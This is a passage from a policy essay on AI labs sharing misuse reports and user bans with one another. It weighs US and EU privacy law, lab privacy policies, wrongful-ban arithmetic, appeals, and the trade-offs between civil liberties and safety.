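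VirusTotal has also leaked its own customers' details. On 29 June 2023 an employee accidentally uploaded a spreadsheet to the platform, where partners and paying customers could open it. SecurityWeek reported that the file covered about 5,600 customers, including some at the FBI, the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. VirusTotal's *Apology and Update on Recent Accidental Data Exposure* (2023) said the file listed company names, account group names and administrators' email addresses. Some customers had set up alerts for files that mentioned their domains, so they noticed the leak quickly, and VirusTotal removed the file within an hour. An attacker could still have used the addresses to send convincing phishing emails.

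### Why conversations reveal more than files

Most malware contains little personal information, but a long conversation with a chatbot may contain someone's symptoms, debts, political views and marriage problems, as well as details about people who never used the chatbot. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, points out that people ask these systems for medical and legal help without the confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer owes them.

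Transcripts of misuse can also contain information about victims. If a fraudster asked a chatbot to personalise a fake invoice for a clerk, the transcript may include the clerk's name, employer and manager. A lab that shared the whole transcript to help catch the fraudster would also share the clerk's details.

Unlike the clerk, who chose to upload a file, a chatbot user doesn't choose to have a lab share their conversation and wouldn't have a chance to remove anything first.

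Litigants and police may also demand the shared copy. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a judge rejected the company's privacy objection to handing over 20 million ChatGPT logs, partly because users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to it (Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Courts can require a company to remove names first, but a shared pool would let litigants and police seek transcripts from several labs in one place.

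### May an American lab show a conversation to a rival?

The main federal law on this is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally bars services that let people send and receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public, from disclosing the contents of users' communications.

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act covers AI companies and that both prompts and answers count as contents. For over 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. A federal agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records, which suggests that the government agrees, but Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. Practitioners quoted in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines,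 New Terrain* also thought that the Act probably covered many chatbots.

A California appeals court read the Act much more narrowly, ruling that Meta and Snap fell outside it because they could access and use their customers' information (Law360's *Meta, Snap Can't Ignore Murder Case Subpoenas, Court Says*). The same reasoning would probably exclude labs, which scan conversations for misuse and often train models on them. The case then went to the state's supreme court. In February 2025 a business group urged that court to hold that the Act still applies when companies can access stored messages for legitimate business purposes, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025).

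If the Act covers labs, a lab can send a conversation to a competitor only under an exception. The table lists the most relevant exceptions.

| Exception | Who may receive the conversation | Does it cover a warning to another lab? |
|---|---|---|
| The user consents | Anyone the consent covers | Possibly, if accepting a privacy policy is enough |
| The provider needs to protect its own rights or property | Anyone, as far as necessary | Only if the warning protects the lab that sends it |
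| Someone is in danger of death or serious injury | Government | No |
| The provider inadvertently finds evidence of a crime | Law enforcement | No |

The exception for protecting the provider is narrow. If a criminal gang is using stolen cards to pay several labs, lab A may need to compare messages with lab B to stop its own losses. But if lab A has already banned the gang and only wants to protect lab B's users, the exception may not apply, because the disclosure mainly protects someone else.

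The emergency exception doesn't allow disclosure to another lab. If a user describes a plan to attack a school, lab A can tell the police, but this exception doesn't let it send the conversation to lab B, even if the user is planning the rest of the attack with lab B's model.

That makes consent important, and OpenAI is already arguing for a broad interpretation of it. A ChatGPT user sued the company in 2026, claiming that tracking code on its website had passed private queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI replied that the user had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). A lab could make the same argument about sharing misuse signals, although this case involves wiretap laws rather than the Stored Communications Act.

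The Act is much less strict about records that don't reveal contents. A provider may give a user's name, email address or internet address to anyone except a government body. So a lab could share a fraudster's email address with another lab, but not automatically with an exchange that a government agency had joined. The reason for banning the user is harder to share, because the Act defines contents to include information about a message's substance or meaning. "Asked for help writing fake invoices" probably counts as contents, and even "fraud" might. The 2015 Act overrides these limits for cyber threat indicators, but not for most other misuse.

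### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so an email address on a ban list needs as much justification as a transcript. Private matching reveals less to the other lab, but each lab still processes personal data.

A lab first needs a lawful basis to share user data. Consent is impractical because a fraudster can refuse or withdraw it, and no general EU law requires labs to warn each other. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the lab to identify a real interest, show that sharing is necessary for it, and check that the user's rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble mentions preventing fraud and protecting networks, which helps justify sharing data about the fake invoices more than data about a user who wrote misleading political tweets. Information that reveals someone's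 political opinions, health, religion or sex life also needs a separate exception.

VirusTotal relied on legitimate interests in its 2023 policy. It argued that malware can take any form, so it would miss threats if it refused every file that might contain personal information. Labs can't easily make the same argument, because VirusTotal receives unknown files from strangers, whereas a lab's reviewers have usually read the conversation and can remove what other labs don't need.

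Data minimisation requires labs to share only the personal data needed for the purpose. In a fraud case, the other labs might need the fraudster's email address, the malicious domain and a sentence about the scheme, but not three months of conversations. Under purpose limitation, a lab that receives the warning may use it to look for fraud but not to improve its advertising, and any new purpose generally has to be compatible with the original one.

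Labs face stricter rules when the data they share accuses someone of a crime. The GDPR lets private companies process data about criminal convictions and offences only where EU or national law authorises it, and countries differ in how they treat mere suspicion. In the Netherlands, companies that want to share a blacklist of suspected offenders generally need a licence from the data protection authority. Recording "broke our terms" instead of "committed fraud" won't help labs much if everyone understands the vaguer label to mean a crime.

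If the data leaves Europe, the lab also needs a legal basis for the transfer. It can rely on an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately, or on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. A central service in the United States would have to settle the legal basis before accepting any entries from Europe.

### What the labs tell their users

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says the company may share users' data with "industry peers". *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same phrase from OpenAI's American policy and from Meta's. It also quotes the current policies of Anthropic and Google, which are less specific about who might receive the data.

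| Company | Who may receive a user's data | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Governments, "industry peers" or other third parties | To prevent fraud or illegal activity, to protect safety, or if OpenAI decides that a user broke its terms |
| Anthropic | Governments, police or "other third parties" | If it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for example to prevent serious harm to people or property |
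| Google | Anyone outside Google | If it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to protect the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public |

All three policies seem broad enough to cover a warning to another lab. OpenAI also says in its policy that it receives information from "trusted security and safety partners", so information can flow in both directions. But a policy alone can't make a transfer lawful, and few users would guess from this wording that a ban on ChatGPT could affect their Claude account.

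OpenAI's policy also doesn't cover the content it processes for business customers, such as companies that use its API. Separate contracts govern that data, so labs might have to change thousands of agreements before sharing it. Much serious misuse could be in that traffic.

Cheon and colleagues mainly studied a related practice, in which companies report users to the police without being asked. They read 27 public documents from six American AI companies, and three of the researchers independently judged each company against criteria such as how serious the danger had to be before it reported a user. Only OpenAI said that people review a conversation before the company decides to report it. None of the six said whether it would tell the user afterwards, although five promise, with exceptions, to notify users when a government requests their data. The companies' practices may be better or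 worse than these documents suggest.

### One mistake, five bans

Suppose that lab A shares 1,000 bans with four other labs, that 2% of the bans are mistaken, and that everyone on the list uses all five labs. If the other four labs automatically ban everyone on the list, 20 innocent people lose access to all five, and lab A's mistakes have caused 80 more wrongful bans.

If labs shared bans as freely as they issue them, there could be many more wrongful bans. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. If other labs had copied every Anthropic ban, many of those people could have lost other accounts while they waited for their appeals to be decided.

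A lab can prevent most of these wrongful bans by reviewing each case before it acts. If its reviewers catch three quarters of the mistakes, each of the four labs wrongly bans 5 of the 20 people, for a total of 20 further wrongful bans instead of 80. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that all four labs wrongly ban a given person is 0.25⁴, about 0.4%, so usually nobody loses all five accounts. If all four labs make the same mistakes, perhaps because their reviewers read the same misleading summary, 5 people lose all five accounts. Reviewers should therefore look at their own lab's evidence and not just at lab A's report.

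Appeals come later and help fewer people. If half of the 20 wrongly banned users appeal and lab A corrects 80% of those cases, eight get their accounts back and 12 don't. Those eight may still have to appeal to four more labs unless lab A's correction automatically reaches every lab that received the original entry.

People also can't appeal effectively if they don't know why they were banned. Someone who has done nothing wrong on lab B's service could show that all their conversations there were harmless and still lose the appeal, because the ban was based on a report from lab A. Lab B could at least say that another company's information contributed and name that company. The GDPR usually requires a company that obtains someone's data from elsewhere to tell them within a month, but it allows exceptions when telling them would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. A lab investigating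 a scam network could reasonably delay the notice, and it wouldn't have to explain which pattern exposed the network.

American credit reporting shows how these remedies can work together. A lender that rejects an applicant because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can dispute an error, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. Most negative entries expire after seven years. Labs would probably want shorter periods for minor misuse, since a student who tried a few jailbreaks shouldn't appear on the list years later. Expiry would also eventually help the 12 people whose wrongful listings nobody corrected, although a year is a long time to be without a tool they use for work.

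European law may make automatic bans risky even for the lab that supplied the report. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be such a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A lab might face the same argument if its automated risk score led four others to ban a small business.

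Outside auditors can find mistakes that nobody appeals. They could check whether reviewers read the evidence, how long corrections take to reach other labs, and whether people who write in some languages are wrongly banned more often. A human-rights assessment like the one BSR did for Lantern looks at a scheme's rules and likely risks, so labs would also need someone to examine individual cases.

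These safeguards work better together, but review has to come first because it prevents harm instead of repairing it. If a threat is immediate, a lab could suspend the relevant feature or account for a day while someone checks the report. An innocent user would then lose a day's work instead of all their accounts.

### Privacy against safety

The civil-liberties objection is partly about people who have not been banned. If they think one company might pass their conversations to another, they may stop asking questions they have every right to ask. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews about reproductive health in which nine women worried about government access to their conversations. They feared that a question about abortion could be flagged as criminal because of a keyword or where they lived. Such fears can deter people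 even if the risk turns out to be small, though they don't prove that labs flag these questions.

A user's intent can also be hard to establish. Cheon and colleagues describe a woman in Florida whom police arrested in September 2026 after Anthropic reported her messages saying she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. According to Cybernews, she said she used Claude as a diary. With a shared misuse service, one lab's interpretation of such messages could damage a user's reputation at several companies before any court had considered the case.

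A pool would also attract governments. Pfefferkorn warns about "reverse" warrants, in which police don't name a suspect but require a company to find everyone who typed a particular prompt. After Google began answering similar warrants for location data, they grew to over a quarter of the US warrants it received, and it eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. If the labs kept prompts in one database, police could search every lab's prompts with one demand, which is another reason not to store the text there.

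The safety counterargument is that protecting one user's privacy can endanger others. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account used for conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. If a lab bans a dangerous user and tells nobody, the ban may only stop the lab from seeing what that user is planning.

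This is a strong argument for telling someone, but in a case like Tumbler Ridge the police can do much more than another AI company, which could close another account but couldn't visit the person or look for weapons. Cheon and colleagues argue that reports to the police should be limited to serious threats to life or safety, and normally to imminent ones with an identifiable target. A warning to another lab has milder consequences, so labs could set a lower threshold for warning each other about organised fraud or malware.

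Sharing is also most useful and least intrusive in those cases. A scam network works across many accounts and companies, and labs can often recognise it by its domains, payment details and methods without reading anyone's private disclosures. A frightened or angry person who writes one alarming message is much harder to judge, and sharing that message with four other labs would help little.

Biological misuse fits this division less well. Someone trying to make a pathogen might ask each lab for a different part of the work, and a missed warning could lead to many deaths. But an honest researcher could ask much the same questions. After experts had reviewed a case, a lab could share a narrow description of it, and another lab could ask for the conversation only if it found a matching user. The review would take time, so the labs would need experts on call.
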